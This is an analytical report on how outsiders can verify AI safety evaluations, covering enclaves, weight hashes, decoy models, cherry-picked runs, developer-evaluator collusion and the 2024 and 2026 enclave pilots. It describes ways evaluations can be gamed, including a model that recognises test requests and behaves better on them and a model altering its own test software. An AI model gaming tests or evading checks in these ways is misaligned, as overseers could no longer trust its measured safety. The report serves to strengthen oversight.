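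*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler questions. When models are asked to pick a random number, letter or colour, they choose some answers more often than others, and the most common answers differ between models. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the pattern of answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a source known to run the right model. For the four advertised models examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when the service used either only the advertised model or only a substitute. But the test can't distinguish a change of model from a change in the model's instructions, and a provider could learn to recognise the five questions.

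| Method | Cost | Users covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving from an enclave | About 3% of output on a busy GPU, for a small model | Those whose software checks the attestation report | The developer has to adopt it |
| Mei and colleagues | Under $0.16 in fees and 2 to 8 minutes of GPU time per audit | The accounts and dates sampled | The tester needs the weights |
| Miao and colleagues | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, plus up to $0.96 once for the stored answers | The accounts and dates sampled | The tester needs a trusted source of answers |

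Both statistical tests require few resources, but neither works directly on A because outsiders don't have A's weights, and the only official source of answers from A's model is the service they are trying to check.

While the tested weights are loaded in the enclave, the evaluation code could ask the model the five simple questions 1,000 times each and enter the answer counts in the record. Anyone could then compare A's public service with those counts, but A would know the questions too. It would be safer for B to write new questions, keep them from A and give the counts only to a regulator. Alternatively, the regulator could collect 200 answers from A's service and submit them to an enclave that holds the tested weights. The enclave would score them and release only the number that the tested model would be unlikely to give. This would require A's help each time but wouldn't expose the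 weights.

Either way, the regulator should send its requests from ordinary accounts in several countries and price tiers, because A could reserve the tested model for accounts it suspects of testing. A suspicious result is a reason to ask A for an explanation, but it doesn't prove fraud, because giving the same model new instructions can also produce such a result. A clean result is good evidence that A did not swap in an unrelated model, but only weak evidence that it did not compress or slightly retrain the tested one.

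### Undeclared models and decoys

Even if all of A's public servers provably run the tested weights, A may have a stronger model that only its own staff use. Hashes cannot rule this out, because a hash only identifies a file that somebody presents.

This matters a great deal between rival states, though hardly at all to a customer. Under a treaty that required each state to test its most capable model for the ability to help design weapons, a state could cheat by submitting a decoy, a weaker model that it built or kept for the purpose. A decoy is simpler than a model that recognises tests and underperforms, because it can't do the dangerous tasks and so has nothing to hide.

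Arms control inspectors face a similar problem. When a state agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, they want to know that the objects it hands over are real, but the state will not let them see the design. One solution is to compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this while keeping the design secret. The host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that adding what the template should produce under a neutron beam brings every detector to the same total. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the template and which on the object. If the two are identical, all the detectors reach that total, which reveals nothing about the design. If material is missing from the object, the totals differ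 from one detector to another.

A match shows that the object is the same as the template, but not that the template was a warhead. If the host supplied a dummy as the template, every identical dummy would pass and the real warheads could stay in storage. Inspectors need a separate reason to trust the template. They could take it at short notice from a missile of their choice that is already on duty, since a state that armed its missiles with dummies would be giving up its deterrent.

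Comparing hashes is even more exact than comparing warheads, because it reveals a difference of a single bit. But as with warheads, if A submitted a decoy, a match between the tested and served weights shows only that the decoy is also on the servers.

The equivalent of a missile on duty is a server doing work that A needs done well. Inspectors could choose servers at random from those that serve paying customers or support A's own engineers, have the weights in memory hashed, and compare the result with the record. A company that ran a weak decoy on all of these servers would lose customers and slow its own work. The method fails for a model on servers the inspectors don't know about, which is where a state would put a secret military model.

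An easier precaution, which can detect crude decoys, is to have the enclave run a test of general ability on the same weights and include that score in the record next to the 2.0%. If the tested model does much worse at mathematics and programming than the product that A sells, it is not the model behind that product. The test would not reveal a second, better model that A doesn't sell.

### What inspections and compute records would have to add

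Weights are much easier to hide than warheads, since a copy fits on a few disks. The computing needed to train a leading model is harder to hide, so most proposals for finding undeclared models start by tracking chips. Inspectors would need a reasonably complete count of a state's advanced chips, a record of what those chips did, and a link from each large training run to the hash of the weights it produced.

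The arithmetic is like that of a financial audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 100,000 advanced chips, which provide 1.2 million chip-months of computing a year, and that training the tested model took 100,000 chip-months. If the records account for only 900,000 chip-months, the missing 300,000 would be enough to train three more models of the same size, whereas a gap of 12,000 would be too small for even one. To rule out another model of that size, the records must leave less than about 8% of the year's computing unexplained.

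Such records do not yet exist in a form that outsiders can check. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that developers had disclosed all relevant training runs. Ansari also rated the possible tools by how close they are to use.

| Tool | Readiness | Main gap |
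|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records of cloud companies | Usable now | Miss data centres that developers own themselves |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperative operators, at 95% accuracy | Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work |
| Monitoring of electricity and heat | Usable now for finding large sites | Can't by itself distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation |
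| Meters built into the chips | Needs research | An estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, and 4 more to spread widely |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could produce verifiable reports of how much computing a training run used, which training techniques it involved and where the model was later deployed. Such reports could connect a training run to the weights that B tested. The paper is a research agenda, and the problems it leaves open include how to resist physical tampering by states. Ansari argues that tamper-proof chips are the wrong goal, and that it would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find, as in nuclear safeguards.

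Even good compute records would not reliably reveal small training runs. More efficient training methods reduce the number of chip-months that a secret model needs, so the 8% in the example would shrink each year. A state could also train the tested model further on weapons data, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it originally. That run would not stand out from the chips' ordinary use, and the new weights would never have to leave the building.

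## Looking for selected results and collusion

Even if A deploys exactly the weights that B tested, a record with no false statements can still mislead. A and B may have run the test many times and published only the run they liked best.

### How choosing the best run lowers the failure rate

Suppose A has trained 20 variants of its model, and each would fail 2% of all the requests that B might write. A variant fails 10 of any 500 on average, but luck alone gives it 5 or fewer about 6.5% of the time. If the variants' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

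1 − (1 − 0.065)^20 ≈ 0.74

A and B could then sign a record showing a failure rate of 1.0% or less for that variant, at most half the true rate. All the hashes and signatures would be genuine.

| Independent runs | Chance that the best has 5 or fewer failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 27 | 84% |

Real variants share most of their training and tend to fail on the same requests, so extra variants give A fewer extra chances than the table suggests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that, under their assumptions, rankings with 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as rankings with 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. If that range held for A, the 84% in the table would fall to between 29% and 72%.

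An outsider usually doesn't know how many runs there were, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts there could be before a published result stopped being good evidence. The same reasoning applies to A's 10 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would have about a 1% chance of 10 or fewer failures in one run of 500. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one such run is just under 5%, and with 20 it is about 18%. So the record is good evidence that the true rate is below 4% only if the outsider can be fairly sure that A made no more than about five attempts.

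Choosing among variants isn't dishonest in itself. If A picks its best variant with its own tests, and B then tests that variant once on requests A has never seen, luck on A's tests won't carry over to B's. The reported score is biased when A and B use the same 500 requests to choose the variant and to score it.

### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-documented case comes from LMArena, the voting site that ranked the experimental version of Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of the site's comparisons. They identified 27 private variants that Meta was testing before it released Llama 4, using about 5,800 of these comparisons, which they scraped between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 variants on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard, and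 the start-up Reka had one. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of all their variants.

To measure what a company could gain from this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The estimates for larger numbers of variants are less convincing, because the paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

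Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this. It replied that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said the simulated gains came from an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. By its own analysis, 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. But it agreed that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 votes had arrived after release.

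The overlapping intervals suggest that the 17-point gap between the copies was luck, but this doesn't answer the main complaint, because a company that is allowed to keep the higher of two scores benefits from that kind of luck. The argument about new votes is stronger, but it depends on voting continuing after release. A and B's enclave receives no new requests after it shuts down, so a lucky 1.0% stands until somebody repeats the test.

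One advantage of A and B's arrangement over a leaderboard is that hidden runs on B's suite need both companies' help. A can't run the suite without B's requests, so B can refuse to take part in a second run if it wants an honest result.

### Fixing the terms before the run

If A and B want outsiders to believe that they didn't select the result, they can publish the test's terms in advance. These should include hashes of the weights, requests, evaluation code and settings, along with the number of runs, a pass mark such as "at most 15 failures in 500", and a promise to publish any result. Without a pass mark, two companies that got 24 failures could decide afterwards that anything under 5% was acceptable. Either company could also refuse to sign a score it disliked if they hadn't promised to publish.

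*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, has a similar requirement. A developer must at least state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

A and B can even fix the choice of model before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a test protocol on March 25, 2026, with a rule that limited the test to mid-tier conversational models released after that date by four named companies. Its main test used the first model that qualified, Grok 4.20. A could likewise promise that B will test the next model A offers to paying customers, which would stop A from waiting to see which variant scores best.

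*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap runs make such registration more necessary, because they make it easier to select results. Some critics consider registration pointless when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily try everything first and register afterwards. The paper's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions of the instructions they tried and on which models. A and B should do the same, although an outsider has to take their word for it.

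### Drawing the requests at random

Advance terms are more convincing if neither company can know which requests the test will use. A and B could arrange this as follows.

1. B writes 5,000 requests, salts and hashes each one, and publishes the hashes as a numbered list.
2. A publishes the hash of its weights.
3. The companies name a future public lottery and publish a rule that turns its winning numbers into 500 positions on the list.
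4. After the lottery, anyone can work out the 500 positions and check that the record contains the hashes at those positions.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind and requires that the outcome of the public source be unpredictable enough and that the parties fix both the source and the rule in advance. If the source were a single random digit, B could work out all ten possible samples beforehand and put mild requests in every position they use. If A and B could choose the lottery afterwards, they could search past draws for a convenient one.

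The random draw also limits how much A and B can gain from hidden rehearsals. Suppose they secretly ran 20 equally good variants on the whole list of 5,000. Luck matters less in a larger sample, so the best variant would fail about 1.6% of the list, or about 8 of a random 500 on average. If they could instead choose the best variant using the final 500 requests, it would typically fail about 5 of them.

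A random draw from B's list doesn't make the list any harder, and it doesn't help if the model recognises tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives a formula for the second problem. If a model fails a proportion p of ordinary requests, recognises a proportion d of test requests, and cuts its failures by a proportion ε on those it recognises, the test will find a failure rate of

p(1 − dε)

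A model that fails 10% of ordinary requests but recognises 80% of test requests, and refuses all of those, would have a measured failure rate of 2.0%. The proposed remedy is to test with real traffic. The auditor secretly picks a random set of future requests, publishes a commitment to that choice, and reveals it after the model has answered. The model can't treat those requests differently because nothing distinguishes them from the others. For A, this would mean letting an auditor read some of its users' conversations, or having an enclave grade them.

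### Recording every run that starts

A and B could still cheat by publishing 20 sets of terms and later pointing to only one. Outsiders therefore need a count of the runs. When the evaluation code starts, it can write a run number and the hashes to a public log, then wait for a receipt before it loads B's requests. It adds the result to the log at the end. A start entry without a result then shows that somebody abandoned a run.

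Abandoned runs matter because the company that rents the machine can switch the enclave off. The enclave hides the count of failures until the end, but harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, so A might guess from a slow run that the model is doing badly. Machines also crash for innocent reasons, and when that happens A and B should repeat the run with the same files and leave both entries in the log. An outsider who sees three starts and one result should treat the result as possibly the best of three.

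Singh and colleagues recommended similar rules for LMArena. They wanted it to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, for example three per company at a time.

A log can't show runs that were never recorded in it. If B wants an honest test, it can withhold its requests until the start entry appears in the log. But if both companies want to hide a run, they can use another enclave whose software doesn't write to the log.

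### What willing partners can do under valid signatures

Joint signing helps the outsider only while A's and B's interests are opposed, because each then has a reason to look for the other's tricks. If both want a low failure rate, they can get one in several ways.

| What A and B do | What the record contains | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a mild test suite | A correct hash of the mild suite | Opening a random sample of requests, or running control models |
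| Share a hard suite beforehand, so that A can train on it | Correct hashes of the suite and the trained weights | New requests written by someone else |
| Repeat the test and bury the bad runs | One genuine run | A leak, or a fresh test |
| Use marking code that misses harmful answers | A correct hash of the code | Running the code on answers that people have already marked |
| Control the machine together and forge the attestation report | A report that passes the outsider's checks | A neutral host, or a repeat run elsewhere |

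Only the last method requires an attack on the hardware. The methods also differ in how much explicit agreement they need. Forging a report takes planning and equipment, and someone involved might reveal it. Choosing a mild suite may need no agreement. If A will test B's model next month, B has a reason to go easy on A even if they never discuss it.

The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors add "canary" data to their test sets. These are marked items that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the set. They help B catch A training on the suite without permission, but they offer no protection if B removes the markers before handing the suite over.

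### When rivals share an interest in looking safe

A and B have opposed interests if they are bidding for the same government contract and a bad score would make A lose the bid. B then has good reason to write hard requests and insist on one run. Their interests are much closer if a legislature is deciding how strictly to regulate the whole industry, or if both companies are about to sell shares and bad news about either would lower the price of both. The interests of rival states could also align, since two leading AI powers might both want to persuade the rest of the world that no limits are necessary.

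*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the discussions. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators the month before. The report contains no evidence that they coordinated, and protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim. Still, it shows that competitors won't necessarily push for disclosure about each other.

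An outsider should be more suspicious of a good score for A than a bad one, just as with a possible forgery. They should be most careful when B had nothing to gain from a bad score.

### How possible collusion changes an outsider's confidence

Suppose a regulator initially thinks A's model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In an honest test, a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

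Now suppose there is a 20% chance that A and B colluded, and that collusion always produces a pass. A safe model then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96, and an unsafe one with probability 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28. The regulator's confidence after a pass is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.28), or about 77%.

| Chance of collusion | Confidence that the model is safe after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
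| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% |

With a 20% chance of collusion, even a perfect test, which every safe model passes and every unsafe one fails, would raise the regulator's confidence only to 83%. Keeping the original test and halving the chance of collusion would raise it just as much. A regulator who already has a reasonable test should therefore put more effort into finding out about the signers than into improving the test.

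The 77% is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that collusion is equally likely whether or not the model is safe, and a company with an unsafe model has more reason to cheat. If the chance of collusion is 5% for a safe model and 35% for an unsafe one, the average is still 20%, but a pass gives only about 70% confidence that the model is safe.

More passes from the same two companies add little. If A and B collude either every time or never, a second pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 77% to about 82%. After ten passes in a row, it is back to 77%, because even a safe model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten honest tests, so an unbroken run of passes is some evidence of collusion. If the second pass comes from a different evaluator, with an independent 20% chance of colluding, the probability rises to about 92%.

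These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI developers and their evaluators collude. Researchers have measured something similar in another industry.

### The Gujarat experiment on third-party auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system, which had four parts.

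- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, often less than it cost to take the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

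Near the end, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system and found that the ordinary audits were misleading. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59%. Auditors put 73% of the particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit.

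The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, they could not tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. They also warned that the effect might fade over time if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

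### How far the Gujarat reforms carry over

Of the four parts, re-checking seems the easiest to transfer. A regulator could pick a fifth of all signed evaluations at random and have someone else repeat them. If A and B colluded every time, the chance that at least one of their evaluations would be re-checked is 67% after five and 89% after ten. The re-checker could use a hash to confirm that the model is exactly the one B tested, an advantage over the engineers in Gujarat, where emissions could change between visits. But the re-checker would need its own requests, because repeating B's mild suite would give the same low failure rate. Re-checking also requires A to keep the weights and the regulator to have the power to demand another run.

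The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. Nobody can measure how hazardous a model is as reliably as engineers can measure the dust from a chimney. Two honestly designed test suites can give very different failure rates. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with the re-check, they might all settle on the same narrow set of requests.

Random assignment would prevent A from choosing a friendly evaluator, which it can do today. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors that November. But few organisations can do the work. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts only twelve members in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation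 groups, and argues that many of them share funders and former staff with one another and with the AI industry. If developers test their rivals, there are even fewer candidates, and the draw should exclude pairs in which each company would test the other.

Pooled payment matters least when the evaluator is a rival like B, which isn't doing the test for the fee. It would help with professional evaluators, who now often depend on the companies they test or on donors with ties to those companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also asks for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report.

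A central fund would solve part of this problem, but developers can offer more than money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, for missing pending job offers and for being unable to stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Random assignment would largely remove that leverage, because the developer would no longer choose which evaluators to invite back. Job offers would need a separate rule, such as a year's wait before an evaluator's staff can join a company they have tested.

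The Gujarat reforms were also backed by a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. AI developers face much weaker consequences. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators and found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate for 86% of them. A has little reason to arrange a good result when a bad one would do it little harm. That will change if governments start granting licences based on signed evaluations, so they should have re-checks in place first.

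### What a third signer adds

A and B could invite a third party, C, that stands to lose if an unsafe model passes. C might be an insurer that will pay for any harm A's model causes, a state that plans to let its hospitals use the model, or a competitor that is not expecting a test from either company. If there is a 20% chance that A and B would collude, and C would join them in a quarter of those cases, the chance of collusion by all three is 5%. This raises the regulator's calculated confidence after a pass from 77% to 87%.

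This works only if C checks something for itself. If C signs the same file without having seen the requests, its signature leaves the regulator at 77%. C should at least choose the host, confirm the number of runs, and write some of the requests without showing them to A or B. Suppose B and C each supply 250 requests, and A's model fails 1 of B's and 30 of C's. The record should give both counts, because the combined failure rate of 6.2% would hide the difference. The gap might mean that B's requests were mild, that A had seen them, or that C's were unfair. An independent expert could open a random sample from each half to find out which.

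C's interests need the same scrutiny as B's. An insurer might overlook a poor result to keep A as a customer, and a competitor might want A to fail regardless of the evidence. A hostile C could also block publication by refusing to sign, so the three should agree beforehand to publish the record even if one of them refuses to sign, with that party's name and reasons.

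## What outsiders could check in the 2024 and 2026 pilot evaluations

Public accounts describe one trial in 2024 and two evaluations in 2026 in which two organisations used an enclave to test one side's model on the other's questions. Outsiders can learn how the arrangement works from these accounts, but they can learn almost nothing about how the models behaved, because the participants published their method but no results.

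### The 2024 trial with public stand-ins

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial by OpenMined with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

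A researcher could write the evaluation code using made-up versions of the two files. Staff on both sides then reviewed, approved and signed the code. The enclave ran it, sent the results to the researcher who had started the run, and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to transfer the files, run the code and return the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that Anthropic could read the evaluation code and that the enclave issued certificates showing that it ran only the code both sides had approved.

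Both organisations signed the program before the run, but not the result afterwards. They also had a shared log of every action in the project. The published account doesn't include the log, the certificates or a score. The model and the questions are public, so an outsider could repeat the test on an ordinary computer, but would first have to know which five questions, which of GPT-2's four sizes and what code the researchers used. These gaps hardly matter, because the researchers wanted to find out how much work it takes for two organisations to agree on a computation, not how well GPT-2 answers five biology questions.

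### Who did what in 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial Google model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded that January, carried out the first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute the second.

| | AVERI's evaluation | Singapore's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | From AILuminate's unused reserve, supplied by MLCommons | The institute's own private set |
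| Subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime | Harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Hardware | Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX enclave and one NVIDIA H100 | GPU enclave on Google Cloud |
| Who marked the answers | AVERI staff | No public information |
| Who received the findings | AVERI, then Google in a confidential report | No public information |

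Both evaluations used PySyft, OpenMined's software for submitting, approving and running each side's files. In AVERI's evaluation, the enclave received Gemini's weights and AVERI's encrypted prompts over encrypted connections. Google's software then ran the model and exchanged data with the rest of the enclave through a Unix domain socket, a channel that connects programs on the same machine without a network. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff marked them.

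In A and B's procedure, by contrast, the evaluation code marks the answers. Trask and colleagues' 2026 technical report also describes a general design in which the evaluator receives only aggregate figures. Human markers can catch harmful answers that a program would miss, but an attestation report can't cover their decisions. At most, it could show that the answers came from a certain program and certain weights.

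### What the participants published

No signed record of the Gemini evaluations is public. Trask and colleagues give no score, number of prompts, hash, measurement or attestation report, and they mention no joint signature on a result.

AVERI published a pilot report by Carly Tryens on the day of the announcement. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises that report, the technical report and Google's post, and concludes that the collaboration published only the method. According to this summary, AVERI's confidential report to Google contained qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. OpenMined refers readers to a post by MLCommons, but searches in December 2026 found neither that post nor any account by the Singapore institute.

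The technical report's list of 30 authors is the nearest thing to a joint signature. It includes staff from all five organisations, with 15 from Google and one from the Singapore institute. An outsider can reasonably believe that the evaluations took place, because otherwise many people with different employers would have to be lying. But the report contains no claim about how safely Gemini answered, so the outsider has no result to check.

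### Google as owner, host and verifier

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the hardware and code fell short of their design. For example, in Google's software for running the model, blacked-out code was supposed to call only functions on the agreed list. But Gemini relies on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the tool that checks hidden passages could not restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

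AVERI's risk was that hidden code might copy its prompts out of the enclave. The local channel made this less likely but did not rule it out, because code that nobody outside Google has read could open another channel. An outsider would worry instead that the hidden code, which helped turn the weights into answers, could have added a filter or an instruction that ordinary customers don't get. Nothing suggests that it did, but no public document would reveal it if it had.

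The operating system is another weak point. The design Trask and colleagues describe calls for reproducible builds of all the software above the chip's firmware. The operating system for Confidential Space, Google's enclave product, has public source code and published reference values, and outside parties have validated its build process. But every build takes a private signing key as input, so nobody without the key can reproduce it. An outsider who had the attestation report could compare its measurement with the published value but could not work out that value independently.

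Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report, so users have to trust Google more, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. They argue elsewhere that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. This is a good argument when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but here Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. If AVERI relied on that service alone, a dishonest Google could have approved a false report without Intel's help. Google also had physical access to the machine, and the TEE.fail attack affects Intel processors with this type of enclave.

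Google had little reason to cheat in a pilot with no public score, and cheating would have put the reputation of its cloud business at risk. The same arrangement would be a serious weakness if Google wanted to advertise a good score or needed one for a licence. The 2024 trial had a more neutral host, because Microsoft owned neither the model nor the questions, but that trial had no secrets to protect. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran its verification services.

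Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with testing very advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own test software, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. A measurement taken only at startup would not detect the change, so the enclave would need additional software to keep checking the program while it ran.

### The prompts, the model version and the number of runs

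Outsiders know more about AVERI's prompts than about B's 500 requests. AILuminate's hazard categories and marking guidelines are public. No model had processed the reserve prompts before. If that is right, Gemini can't have memorised them, although it may have trained on similar ones.

It is harder to tell which rules AVERI applied. Trask and colleagues call the benchmark version 1.0 in one place and refer to the hazards and criteria of version 1.4 in another. Both may be correct if AVERI marked older prompts by newer rules, but a reader can't confirm this. AVERI representatives also sat on the working groups that wrote the criteria. This probably helped AVERI's staff apply them as intended, but it also means the markers were not independent of the people who wrote the rules.

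If anyone published a score, its precision would depend on the number of prompts. For example, if AVERI marked 100 answers and found none harmful, that would rule out only failure rates above about 3% on similar prompts, with 95% confidence. MINT Research's phrase "small-scale quantitative" suggests that the figures in the confidential report might not support a precise estimate.

Even less has been published about the Singapore evaluation. The public record doesn't include the languages, the number of prompts, the marking rules or any examples. The institute belongs to an international network of government evaluators. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in the network's series on good practice, advises giving enough information for others to understand and trust a result. The institute hasn't gone against this advice, because it has announced no result, but if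 it releases a score, it will have to publish much more about the test to follow it.

It is also unclear which version of Gemini the evaluators tested. Isaac and colleagues, in Google's announcement, mention only "a Gemini Flash Lite model", but Trask and colleagues specify Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Even that name does not identify one set of weights. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a June 2025 preview under the name, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), published the following month, says the company may improve or revise the model. A hash of the weights would distinguish these versions, but only Google could link that hash to the model customers receive.

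Trask and colleagues write that the weights entered the enclave "uncompressed". If Google serves customers a compressed version, the evaluators tested a slightly different model. The hidden instructions, filters and sampling settings may also have differed from those customers get. Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that later versions of OpenMined's system could stop a company from replacing an audited model with an unaudited one. The published description of the 2026 pilot includes no such safeguard.

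Trask and colleagues open their report with Meta's 27 private variants as an example of why people distrust benchmarks. An enclave alone wouldn't have prevented that kind of selection. Google could not run AVERI's test without AVERI, but the documents don't show how many times they ran it or whether anyone had promised to publish a score. Payment is a smaller concern. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no compensation for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

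### What the pilots achieved

The participants mainly wanted to protect both sides' secrets, and by their account they succeeded. According to OpenMined, the evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and Google never saw the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers. The 2024 trial showed that the steps could work, but neither side had anything to lose in it. In 2026, Google's security and legal staff had to accept the use of confidential weights in a new kind of system, and MLCommons had to risk its reserve prompts.

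Outsiders gain something from this even without a score, because MLCommons can reuse the reserve prompts if they stayed secret, and later scores will be less open to the suspicion that the model had seen the test. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations, where sending the prompts to the developer may be unacceptable. The pilot also gives some idea of how much work the method takes. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements rather than the pilot, and consider legal agreements and code review the larger burden.

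Outsiders need evidence that outlasts the enclave, which the confidentiality promised to the two parties does not provide. Schnabl and colleagues designed their prototype to produce such evidence, but their task was easier because they tested an openly available model on public benchmarks and had no secrets to protect. The 2026 participants protected real secrets but published no attested result, so neither project showed that one evaluation can both protect secrets and give outsiders proof.

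Outsiders will soon need such evidence more. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028. Readers of those summaries will want to know whether anything besides the auditor's and the developer's word supports the findings.

### What would have let outsiders check more

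The participants could have added several things without revealing any weights or prompts.

1. A hash of Gemini's weights, a salted hash of the prompts and marking criteria, and a hash of the answers, all covered by the attestation report. AVERI could then have committed to its mark for each answer, and a second team could have re-marked a random sample in confidence.
2. The original reports from the Intel and NVIDIA chips. Outsiders could have checked these against the manufacturers' certificates without relying on Google's verification service.
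3. The number of prompts in each hazard category, the version of the criteria, the model's settings and the number of runs. These would have been useful even without a score.
4. A statement from Google naming the dated version of Gemini that matched the hash and listing any differences from the public service.
5. Signatures from Google and the evaluator on one file containing all of this.

The first and third would have been the easiest, since hashing takes little time and AVERI must already have known how many prompts it used. The second might have needed changes to Google's cloud service. None of them would have revealed what Google's hidden code did, so an independent reviewer would still have had to read that code in confidence.

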